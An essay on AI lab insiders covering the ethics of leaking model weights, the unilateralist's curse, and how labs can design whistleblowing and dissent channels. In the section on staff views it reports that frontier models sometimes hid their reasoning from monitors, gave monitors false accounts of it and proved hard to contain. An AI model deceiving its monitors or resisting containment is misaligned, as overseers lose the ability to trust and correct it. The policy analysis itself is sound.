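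Davis's alternative, quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, derives the obligation "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". In a later version summarised by CIO Wiki, an employee must speak out if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. The theory covers only current employees, which seems too narrow because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI before he signed the Right to Warn letter, would not count as a whistleblower.

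The engineer works on the model that her chief executive means to misuse, so on Davis's view she has a strong reason to disclose the plan, even if she doubts that anyone will act on it. The same reasoning does not support releasing the model. The executive would still have the model the engineer helped to build, and she would also have contributed to whatever strangers did with their copies. Someone who mainly wants no part in the wrong would do better to disclose the plan and stop working on the model.

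Kline defends the older view and replies that Davis misread both the theory and the cases. He mainly objects that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowers despite the damage to a company's reputation, jobs and shareholders. The public probably cares more about the harm whistleblowers expose than about their consciences. If so, it has no reason to welcome an act of conscience that may do more harm than it prevents.

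Another justification, mentioned in an Oxford University Press publication, is that whistleblowing is right whenever it increases people's autonomy. This view is the most favourable to release, because people with their own copy of a model can use it without a company's permission. But release would also let extortionists use the model freely, which would take some autonomy from their victims.

### Leaks that break the law

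The philosopher Candice Delmas takes up a harder case, in which someone breaks the law to publish state secrets. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls this "political vigilantism", by which she means crossing the boundaries around state secrets in order to challenge how the state allocates or uses power. In a democracy she considers it wrong unless something overrides the objection, because citizens have collectively decided who holds which powers. She thinks it may be justified under three conditions:

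- The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or policies that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The whistleblower has generally tried lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- The whistleblower takes serious precautions to minimise harm, including choosing the recipients carefully and editing the material.

Nobody elected the engineer's chief executive, so the company's secrets lack the democratic backing that protects state secrets. The engineer has still promised to keep them, but Delmas argues that the moral weight of a promise depends partly on its content. A promise to conceal a crime has little weight, but a promise not to give away a powerful model is reasonable and remains so despite the executive's misconduct.

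The public can learn about wrongdoing from leaked messages but learns very little from released weights. The two acts are more alike in whether the insider must try lawful routes first. Delmas excuses Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, for not complaining internally first. Four others from the agency had already tried, and the government had prosecuted one of them, Thomas Drake. An insider who had watched her company punish colleagues who complained could also reasonably skip its internal channels, but that would not excuse her from trying a prosecutor.

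Only the disclosure can meet the harm condition. Snowden gave his documents to journalists who removed dangerous details, and Delmas considers his method close to exemplary. She faults Chelsea Manning and WikiLeaks for not editing diplomatic cables that identified people who had spoken in confidence, though she thinks the benefits may still have justified that leak. An insider who releases a model cannot black out its dangerous parts or choose who downloads it. The insider may also underestimate the danger, because later improvements can make a model much more capable than its first tests showed, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out. The paper calls for independent evaluation before anyone publishes a model that might help to make weapons of mass destruction, but an insider acting in secret cannot obtain one.

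Delmas considers the objection that misguided people will leak things they should not. She replies that this risk is close to nil if the leakers meet the last two conditions. That is optimistic even for documents, and the reply cannot be made for model weights.

### One mistaken estimate is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of many well-meaning people can take an action alone, the action becomes likely even if most of them judge it harmful. In one example, researchers working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

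Suppose that each of N insiders can release a model, and that the release has a true value V to the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each insider estimates V with a random error and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. Let the errors be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let V be −1, so that the net harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it.

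An insider will then approve of the release only if her error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time, so she holds back with a probability of 0.841. All N insiders hold back with a probability of 0.841^N, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.841^N. The table also gives the results for releases that are more clearly harmful.

| Insiders who can act | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
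|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 74% |

If six of ten insiders had to agree, the chance of a release with V = −1 would be only about 0.2%. When any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the value of release, much as the bidder who most overestimates the prize often wins an auction. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting.

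Disclosures have the same problem, since any of the ten could make a mistaken accusation. But a prosecutor or an editor usually has to believe the accusation before it does much damage. If one such person judges independently, with the same margin of error as the insiders, the chance that a mistaken accusation goes ahead falls from 82% to about 13% (16% of 82%). When an insider uploads a system, no one makes a similar check before the first download.

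Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and expects the curse to do most damage where society has no later checks of this kind ready. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little harm, because years of trials will probably reveal the side effects. Such checks are often missing for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong gives future AI as an example of all three.

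### Shared errors, fear and guilty majorities

Insiders at one laboratory read the same documents and talk to the same people, so their errors will not be independent. Suppose that half the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share. With ten insiders and V = −1, the chance that at least one releases the system falls from 82% to about 54%, because their judgments are more likely to agree. But a vote becomes a weaker safeguard, since the chance that six of the ten approve a release rises from 0.2% to about 8%.

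Fear keeps many people from acting on what they believe. If only one in ten of those who favour the release dares to act, the chance of a release by a group of ten falls from 82% to about 15%. Fear also prevents good disclosures. If a disclosure has a true value of +1, at least one of ten fearless insiders would almost certainly come forward. If only one in ten of those in favour dares to, nobody comes forward about 42% of the time.

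*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, argues that such pressures are so strong that a general rule against acting alone would do more harm than good. Its examples of people who did good by defying those around them include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust. This is a good argument against silencing whistleblowers but a weaker defence of releasing a model, because the post accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. It adds that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in that area.

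A majority may also oppose a disclosure because it would expose them. One commenter on the post observes that most of the people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers were involved in what the papers revealed. If six of the ten people with access to a model are helping the executive, they will outvote the other four to protect him. Requiring everyone to agree would be worse. Even among ten honest people, there is an 82% chance that at least one would wrongly veto a disclosure with a true value of +1. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

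### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity" for people who could each act alone. Under this principle, each person makes themselves less likely to act, by enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest three ways to follow it.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, as Connor Leahy did before he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. An insider who does not know whom to trust may be unable to do this. People can also still disagree afterward, and with some secrets, sharing the information is itself the act in dispute.

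Someone who cannot consult the others can still discount her own estimate of the release's value. If she alone is willing to act, she is probably the most optimistic person in the group, so she should ask what the release would be worth if everyone else had considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this discount for a case where the true value is as likely to be good as bad and varies about as much as the errors in people's estimates. In a group of two, a person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. They admit that few people could do this calculation for a real decision.

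The size of the group depends on the question. The engineer may be the only honest person who has seen the executive's messages, in which case her colleagues' silence is not evidence against the plot. But everyone who works with the model can judge whether publishing it would be safe. If none of them has published it, that is weak evidence that they think it would be unsafe, though they may also be afraid or may never have considered it. She therefore has more reason to trust her own judgement about the plot than about the release.

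The third way is to leave the decision to a rule or to the group, whatever one privately believes, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though nobody would accept it. More realistic rules are to obey existing laws and institutions, to hold a vote, or to act only if a majority would probably vote in favour. In 1974, American microbiologists jointly suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following year could agree on guidelines. A company could set up a similar joint review, but an insider acting in secret can only guess how others would vote.

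The obvious objection to deciding by an imagined vote is Daniel Ellsberg's case, since most of his colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the imagined voters could include members of the public. They also suggest that people in the past may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse was a useful correction. Including the public is fair because citizens have a stake in what their government hides, but it also lets an insider choose imagined voters who agree with her.

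Together, these tests allow a release only in an unusual case. The model would have to give attackers little they did not already have, yet give the executive an advantage that he would lose once others had it, and these two conditions will seldom both hold. It would also have to be true that no one the insider could privately trust with the model or the evidence was in a position to help, and that she honestly expected most informed people to agree with her.

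### What laboratory staff think of release

An insider imagining such a vote in late 2026 would have had some idea of how it might go. Mills reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to her sources, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

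These employees were debating releases by the companies themselves, presumably with safeguards. Anyone who thinks those releases are too dangerous should object even more to a leak. Conscience can therefore lead an insider to protect a model as well as to leak it. If a model can mislead the professionals who monitor it, an insider should be wary of her impression that it is safe to publish.

The report relies on sources familiar with the debates inside the companies, not on a poll of staff. Nobody asked staff whether they would publish a model to stop a seizure of power, and some might answer differently if they knew about a plot.

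Keeping the models inside the companies, with outsiders getting access only through particular products, would reduce the risk of misuse by strangers but leave the strongest AI with the few people whom an insider like the engineer fears. Some of the people Mills spoke to favour this approach. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and employees at more than one company said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An insider who worries about both dangers has good reason to tell a regulator what the internal models can do, but not to publish the models.

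### Hall, Ellsberg and Zimmermann

Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory building the American atomic bomb, when he began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in late 1944. They included information about implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb. He had left-wing sympathies, and he said decades later that he had also feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons, especially if a depression followed the war. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. Much of the evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret.

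Hall resembles an insider who releases a model to break a monopoly, and he is a counterexample to the idea that altruists hardly matter in the spread of weapons. His colleagues had no chance to argue with him. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviets much of the same information, so nobody can say how much difference Hall made. The Soviet Union ended the monopoly in 1949 when it tested a close copy of the American bomb. Hall later thought he might have helped prevent a nuclear war, but he had also helped arm Stalin, and historians cannot determine which mattered more.

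The comparison fails because far more people could use published weights than could use Hall's secret. Hall gave it to one government, which still needed reactors, plutonium and years of industrial work to build a bomb. A criminal gang could have done nothing with it. Anyone can download published weights and run them on rented machines. Hall was also trying to balance one state against another, whereas the engineer wants to stop a private executive whom her own government could arrest.

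Joseph Rotblat, who was also at Los Alamos in 1944, instead left the American atomic project. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 he realised a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He could stop his own work, but he could not take back what he had told other people.

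Ellsberg, a military analyst, tried to interest members of Congress in the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, before he gave them to *The New York Times* in 1971. He held back the volumes on diplomatic negotiations to avoid disrupting peace talks. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. Delmas notes that no evidence ever supported the government's claim that the papers had endangered troops.

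He is a good precedent for handing over the executive's messages. But the papers mainly helped readers judge what their leaders had done, while a model lets its users do things themselves. A closer precedent for releasing a model is from 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation. Its staff argued that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite, and that breaking it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were right.

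In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that encrypts email, because he feared that Congress would require communications companies to let the government read people's messages. Copies soon spread abroad. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition, and federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported PGP illegally. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

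PGP is the most encouraging precedent for someone who hopes to limit power by publishing software. A single copy protected its user's messages no matter how many computers the government owned. But Zimmermann wrote the program himself using published mathematics, and owed no employer secrecy. PGP could also hide a criminal's messages, but nobody could use it to break into a hospital's computers.

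An AI insider would come closest to his position by sharing something useful only for defense, such as a warning to the email company about the flaws her chief executive meant to exploit.

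## How a lab can build channels for dissent

An insider who decides not to act alone still has to tell someone, and the nearest people who could stop a bad plan usually work at the same company. Most large AI developers now give staff a formal way to reach those people. How well this works depends mainly on who reads the message and what that person has the authority to do.

### Misconduct and disputed decisions

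An employee who says a colleague faked a safety test is reporting misconduct, and an investigator can gather evidence and find out whether it happened. An employee who thinks the company is about to release a model that is too dangerous, even though the model legitimately passed every required test, is objecting to a lawful decision. In that case, everyone may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

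A hotline serves only the first employee. Compliance officers or lawyers usually run it, and they check whether anyone broke the law or company policy. If no one did, they close the file. Few of them could judge whether a test of a model's weapons knowledge was hard enough, and they seldom have the power to delay a release. The second employee needs a dissent channel, in which experts who did not make the decision review it and someone with the authority to change it must respond.

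Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, similarly distinguishes reporting mechanisms, which are used to inform leaders of a disagreement but oblige them to do little, from resolution mechanisms, which are meant to settle it. She recommended a resolution mechanism for a hypothetical government-run project because agencies generally use those for technical disputes.

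Many AI staff are now unhappy about decisions that break no rule. The employees who told Mills that their companies' internal models were too unsafe to release were mostly objecting to a risk rather than accusing a colleague. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. If such people have only a hotline, they will reasonably turn to petitions and reporters.

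OpenAI has a partial channel for dissent. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a separate track for AI safety concerns, which include weak safeguards and emerging risks as well as breaches of its safety framework. The compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can stop there or escalate the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI tells staff that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". The review mainly checks how the company reached a decision, so an employee who believes that the right people, fully informed, made a terrible choice gets little from it unless the compliance team escalates.

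The two tracks should still share one entrance, because a worried person often can't tell which she needs.

### Following a concern from submission to referral

People should be able to submit a concern with or without their names. A named report is easier to investigate, but anonymity brings in people who would otherwise stay silent. An anonymous sender needs a way to log back in and answer questions, or the inquiry may stall at the first missing detail. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a surrogate, a colleague who argues the case so that the dissenter can stay hidden. Channels usually fail at this stage because staff don't trust them. Managers can spot this distrust when they first learn of a problem from a newspaper and find that nobody had raised it inside.

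The recipient should acknowledge the report within a day or two and give the sender a case number and the date of the next message. If an automatic reply is followed by silence, the sender cannot tell whether the inquiry is slow or has been dropped, and other people tend to raise the same warning again. *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, recounts that safety staff at X and xAI repeatedly warned managers that the companies' tools could produce sexual images of children. Former employees later gave internal documents to *The Washington Post*.

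Next, the company has to assign the case to someone outside the reporting line of everyone involved. This could be an internal auditor, an outside law firm or, for a technical dispute, a small panel of experts. If a report names an executive, the software should send it straight to an independent director, since an employee who has to forward it by hand might warn the executive. Companies often make the mistake of choosing a handler whose budget or promotion depends on the accused. Over a few years, complaints about senior people then take longer and end without a finding more often than complaints about junior ones.

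Investigators need the right to read messages, training records and test results without asking the project's leaders. They should preserve the records before they interview anyone. In a dispute over a lawful decision, the dissenter also needs to see the evidence behind it, or the decision makers can win by citing tests she has never read. Companies often refuse access, saying the material is too sensitive. A final report based almost entirely on interviews with the people responsible is a sign that the company refused access to the records.

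When a lab decides on a concern, it should write down the facts, its response to the main arguments, who made the decision and any minority view. If the risk is disputed, it should also explain what new evidence would change the decision. The usual problem is vagueness. If the person who raised the concern learns only that the lab consulted the relevant stakeholders, she can't tell which of her arguments failed, and neither can a director who reads the file a year later.

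The employee should then be able to appeal to directors who are independent of management and have their own technical adviser. A disputed release or contract should wait until the appeal is decided, unless those directors vote to go ahead, because winning the appeal afterwards would be worthless. An appeal is not a safeguard if it goes back to the executive who approved the original decision. If no appeal has succeeded over a long period, that is a reason to check whether this is happening, and more so if nobody has appealed at all.

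Finally, the company should tell staff in writing which outside bodies they may contact, and about what. The Right to Warn signatories asked for such a route in 2024, and OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers was partly about the lack of agreed limits. Staff should be able to approach a public authority without getting permission or finishing the internal process first. This promise often fails because a confidentiality agreement contradicts it, so a lawyer should check the two documents for conflicts in advance.

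Some dangers need a faster response than these channels allow. Toyota lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop the line when they see a fault. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes similarly letting any technical employee pause a training run through a single duty officer. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. A saboteur could misuse this power, but she thinks requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage.

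### Two American dissent programmes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has one of the most developed processes for resolving dissent. Under its Differing Professional Opinions programme, an employee can contest the agency's position on a technical question. A three-person panel reviews the case, and its members ideally have relevant expertise and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can act through a surrogate and can appeal.

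Michael Peck, a former US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the agency's formal dissent programme in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that essential equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency ruled against him in May 2014 and rejected his appeal that September. It gave him a reasoned answer and published the file, but the process took about 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout. An AI company could train, release and replace a model in that time. Even a formal programme does not keep every dispute inside an agency. In 2016 seven NRC engineers worried about an electrical flaw in reactors petitioned the NRC as private citizens.

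The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, is closer to a reporting mechanism. Diplomats send the department's planning staff their objections to foreign policy, and no independent panel decides who is right. The channel's rules call for an acknowledgement within two working days and a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days.

Fifty-one officials used the State Department's Dissent Channel in 2016 to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, and about 1,000 signed an objection to President Trump's travel ban in January 2017. Both documents reached the press. The White House press secretary responded to the travel ban objection by saying the diplomats should "get with the program or they can go". A remark like that from someone so senior makes it hard to believe in a rule against retaliation.

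The 2021 cable from Kabul shows how a slow timetable could let a reply come too late. On 13 July, 23 embassy staff warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Kabul fell on 15 August. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said he had read and answered the cable, but a reply that took the full 30 working days would have arrived on 24 August.

These cases are famous, so they are poor evidence of how often either programme changes a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, although most agencies forbid retaliation. According to the government's Office of Special Counsel, it is untested whether whistleblower statutes cover the use of these channels. A laboratory could borrow the NRC's panel and the State Department's deadlines, but it would need a much faster panel and much shorter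 deadlines.

### Decisions that should not wait for a complaint

A channel works only if somebody notices a problem and is willing to speak. Certain decisions are dangerous enough, and easy enough for a few people to take quietly, that several people should review them whether or not anyone objects:

- training a model towards an aim that its published description omits, above all loyalty to a particular person;
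- accepting a new military, police or intelligence customer, or loosening the limits on an existing one;
- giving anyone a version of a model without safeguards;
- weakening the monitoring of AI agents or of staff with privileged access;
- overruling a safety team's advice against a release.

At least one reviewer should come from outside the project, and each reviewer should record a separate opinion. Without such a rule, one person can change how a system behaves. In May 2025, according to AIWI, a "rogue employee" at xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, which then promoted a conspiracy theory about white genocide.

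Military customers belong on the list partly because companies' rules on military use have changed so quickly. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use since 2024. Some staff may therefore be working under a different policy from the one in place when they joined.

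Review also helps people doing legitimate secret work. Researchers who plant a hidden loyalty in a model as an experiment can register it with the reviewers first. If an engineer finds it and complains, the reviewers can tell her within a day that it was authorised.

It is often unclear who at an AI company could stop a bad decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and could not identify a body at Google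 DeepMind that could halt a deployment independently of executives.

Each extra reviewer slows a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a board decide reversible matters by simple majority and require a larger majority for decisions it may not be able to undo. By that standard, a trial contract the company can cancel needs less scrutiny than publishing weights.

### What the companies offer their staff

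The Future of Life Institute graded whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. It gave zero wherever it found no information. The scores therefore measure what companies have written down and disclosed, which may differ from how they treat people who raise concerns.

| Company | Score | What staff can report | Who receives it | Anonymity | Deadlines |
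|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Breaches of its safety framework; an unpublished policy covers other misconduct | An emergency alert system, a general forum and a channel for breaches | Yes, with two-way contact | No points for any |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Breaches of law, Google's code of conduct and safety commitments | Several offices, with a separate route for complaints about executives | No points for two-way contact | Almost none |
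| OpenAI | 5.4 | Misconduct and, separately, AI safety concerns | Managers, compliance, HR, legal, security or a hotline | Yes, with two-way contact | Two business days to acknowledge misconduct reports and 30 days for an update |
| Meta | 4.7 | Breaches of law and its code; rules for catastrophic AI risks are in development | Under the planned rules, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, under the planned rules | No points for any |
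| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | 1.0 | Imminent threats to public safety, among other things | Government agencies and several internal channels | No points for two-way contact | No points for any |

The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous contact, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks for it would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6.

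OpenAI's deadlines earned full marks, but under its policy they apply only to misconduct reports. Someone who raises a safety concern is told when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for finishing it. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for the reports it covers, so the law may give that person more than the policy does. OpenAI also asks contractors to go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. That employer may know little about AI and may want to keep OpenAI as a customer.

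Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the company's three routes. When Anthropic first published its policy on breaches of the safety framework, AIWI pointed out that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic does use an outside firm, NAVEX, to take anonymous reports. A February 2026 revision let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure of what they have seen.

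Google has published no full whistleblowing policy for DeepMind, and in 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that nothing had changed since the institute's previous survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In that survey, Anthropic said its policy was not public either. OpenAI had already published the first version of its policy, after the outcry over its non-disparagement agreements. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew thought the latest updates could push other companies to follow.

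Meta's score shows the limits of grading written policies. The institute called Meta's policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. An employee deciding whether to speak will probably give her case more weight than the code of conduct.

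The institute cites Microsoft, which it did not grade, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, for publishing annual whistleblowing statistics. Microsoft's staff can go to a manager, HR, the legal department or an Integrity Portal that accepts anonymous reports, though its published standards of conduct set no fixed deadline for a reply. In November 2025, after a dispute over the Israeli military's use of its cloud services, Microsoft widened the portal beyond an ordinary misconduct hotline by adding an option for concerns about how people develop or use its technology.

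None of the five companies in the table earned a point for measuring whether its system works, having an outsider certify it, or checking for retaliation during the year after a case. Only Google earned any points for a right of appeal, and it got half marks.

Employees may be unable to enforce even a generous policy. AIWI warns that internal policies do not create legal rights unless they explicitly grant them and the employment contract does not cancel them. It also cites research in which over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Employees who use the approved channel can therefore still face retaliation, though the figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside, since most employees tell a manager first. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's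 dismissals expose the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves.

### Two million internal reports

The largest body of evidence on internal reporting comes from outside AI. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms, supplied by a provider of such systems. They examined how much information people gave, how managers reviewed it and what happened next. They also compared firms whose staff used the systems a lot with firms whose staff did not.

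Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* links heavier use of internal whistleblowing systems to less legal trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the gap between an average firm and a heavy user, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less in total settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

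*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) compares a firm to a family in which a teenager brings problems to the dinner table. It concludes that more reports don't necessarily mean more wrongdoing and may show that managers are trying to catch it early. The conclusion is plausible, but well-managed firms may receive more reports and also face fewer lawsuits for other reasons, and the data can't fully separate these explanations.

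The reports also concerned theft, harassment, financial manipulation and the like. They are evidence for building a good misconduct hotline, but almost no evidence about disputes over lawful risks. Lawsuits are not a good measure of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Protecting weights without silencing people

A lab's security team has good reason to monitor staff, because nobody can recover model weights once they are published. The lab should limit who can open the weights file, log who does and investigate unusual activity. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* describes an insider risk team at OpenAI that does this work. But a company can also use access records like these to identify who read an embarrassing memo the day before it appeared in the news.

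OpenAI's security staff reportedly built a custom version of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to AIWI, which drew on reporting by The Information, the system had access to internal messages, email and documents. Staff gave it news articles, and it looked for employees who had been able to see the leaked information. This method can identify someone who disclosed a crime as easily as someone who leaked a launch date for fun. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used it to punish a protected disclosure, but employees who know about it may be reluctant to put concerns in writing.

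OpenAI's policy invites staff to bring complaints to security investigators. It also classes unauthorised disclosure as misconduct and lists security among the teams that investigate misconduct, so the same team could receive complaints and investigate leaks. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, but separating the two roles more clearly would mean it didn't have to catch each conflict case by case.

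Complaint handlers should keep their files in a system that security staff cannot read, and should answer to a committee of independent directors. Security investigators should have no power to search for the author of a complaint. If they believe the author has also committed a serious breach, such as copying weights, they should take their evidence to a lawyer who works for the committee. The lawyer can decide whether the investigators need the author's name.

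Employees must not be able to use a complaint to protect themselves when they steal. Security staff should always be free to stop a transfer of weights immediately, without asking anyone whether the employee has an open case. The extra review should take place after the transfer is stopped and before the company disciplines the employee. An auditor can sample past leak investigations to check whether staff kept to these limits.

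Evidence is easier to handle if employees don't have to copy it. An employee who reports a concern can tell the handler which messages or records to look for, and the handler can retrieve them from the company's systems. This keeps trade secrets where they are and protects the employee from being accused of taking documents.

Tight access can weaken internal reporting. If only five people can see a training run, a report about it is barely anonymous, and fewer people can notice a problem. Giving auditors and some safety staff access helps with both, though each additional person could also leak. Examining sensitive projects at random intervals is another partial remedy, because an inquiry then does not reveal that somebody complained.

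### A complaint about the chief executive

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco reports her chief executive's plan to use the company's model to break into officials' email. The timetable below is fast because the harm could happen soon and the chief executive could destroy evidence.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The engineer describes the messages she saw and where they are. Because she names an executive, the system sends the report only to the chair of the board's audit committee and an outside law firm. |
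| Hour 4 | A lawyer on duty replies through the system and asks how soon the break-in might happen. |
| Day 1 | The chair has the messages and access records preserved. Any use of the model against outside networks now needs approval from two people whom the chief executive does not manage. |
| Day 2 | The engineer receives a case number, the name of the lead investigator, the date of the next update and a list of authorities she can contact immediately. |
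| Day 3 | The law firm tells the independent directors whether the messages appear to show a planned crime. If they do, the directors inform prosecutors and ask before taking any step that could alert the executive. |
| Days 4 to 14 | Investigators examine the evidence and interview witnesses. The executive has a chance to respond once the prosecutors agree. |
| Day 15 | The engineer and the independent directors receive a written decision. |
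| Day 22 | Her time to appeal runs out. |
| Day 30 | The independent directors decide any appeal and send her their reasons. |
| Months 3, 6 and 12 | Someone outside her management line checks her pay, duties and performance ratings for signs of retaliation. |

The first day's step is the most likely to fail. A chief executive can normally give orders to the security team, so the board has to give the chair authority over records and model access before any complaint arrives. If the accusation is false, requiring two approvals for a couple of weeks will do the company little harm. The engineer can also call a prosecutor immediately, and should if the break-in may be hours away.

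The route would be different if the executive planned to sell the model lawfully to a police force that the engineer thought would use it to intimidate critics. Prosecutors would have no crime to investigate. On day 3 the case would go to a three-person panel, including an expert on the model and someone who understands policing. The company would wait to sign the contract until the engineer had a written answer and the time for an appeal had passed.

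### How a board could judge the channel

A board can easily count the reports it receives, but it can also easily misread the total. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, compliance officers describe executives whose goal was to have no reports. A company can achieve that by not telling anyone that the reporting system exists. NAVEX sells such systems, so it has an interest in making this point, but the point is sound. Directors should worry if reports fall to almost nothing while staff are complaining to journalists.

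To judge how quickly the channels work, the board should see both the typical and the longest waits for an acknowledgement, a written decision and the result of an appeal, with separate figures for misconduct and disputed decisions. Otherwise, a good average for harassment cases could hide a safety dispute that nobody has answered for months. The board should also know how many decisions changed after a dissent. No particular number is correct, but if no decision ever changes, a director should read several files in full.

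A lab should measure separately whether staff trust its channels for raising concerns. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. An anonymous survey can ask whether staff know where to take a concern and whether they would use the channel. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% should agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. The lab should show the results for safety and security teams separately, since they are the most likely to have something to report.

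Retaliation is hard to detect with statistics because so few people use these channels. Suppose ten people raise concerns in a year and 10% of all staff normally leave each year. Even without retaliation, one of the ten would leave on average, and there is about a 7% chance that three or more would. Three departures would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of retaliation. An outside reviewer should read the file of everyone who raised a concern after a year and interview those who left.

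The board can also test the channel by having an outside firm submit a realistic complaint about a senior executive. Only the audit committee's chair would know that it was an exercise. The firm could record who saw the complaint, how long each step took and whether the executive heard about it.

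## Outside bodies that can receive a concern or inspect a model

An internal channel is of little use to someone who suspects both the chief executive and the directors. She needs to be able to report to someone outside the company who has a way to check whether she is right. This doesn't require a public copy of the model, because an outsider can test it on the company's machines, read the training records, search logs of staff use, and interview the people who built it.

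Which of these is worth doing depends on what the insider fears. Tests and training records may help expose a secret loyalty, but they would reveal little about the break-ins that the engineer in San Francisco fears, because the plan for them is in her chief executive's messages.

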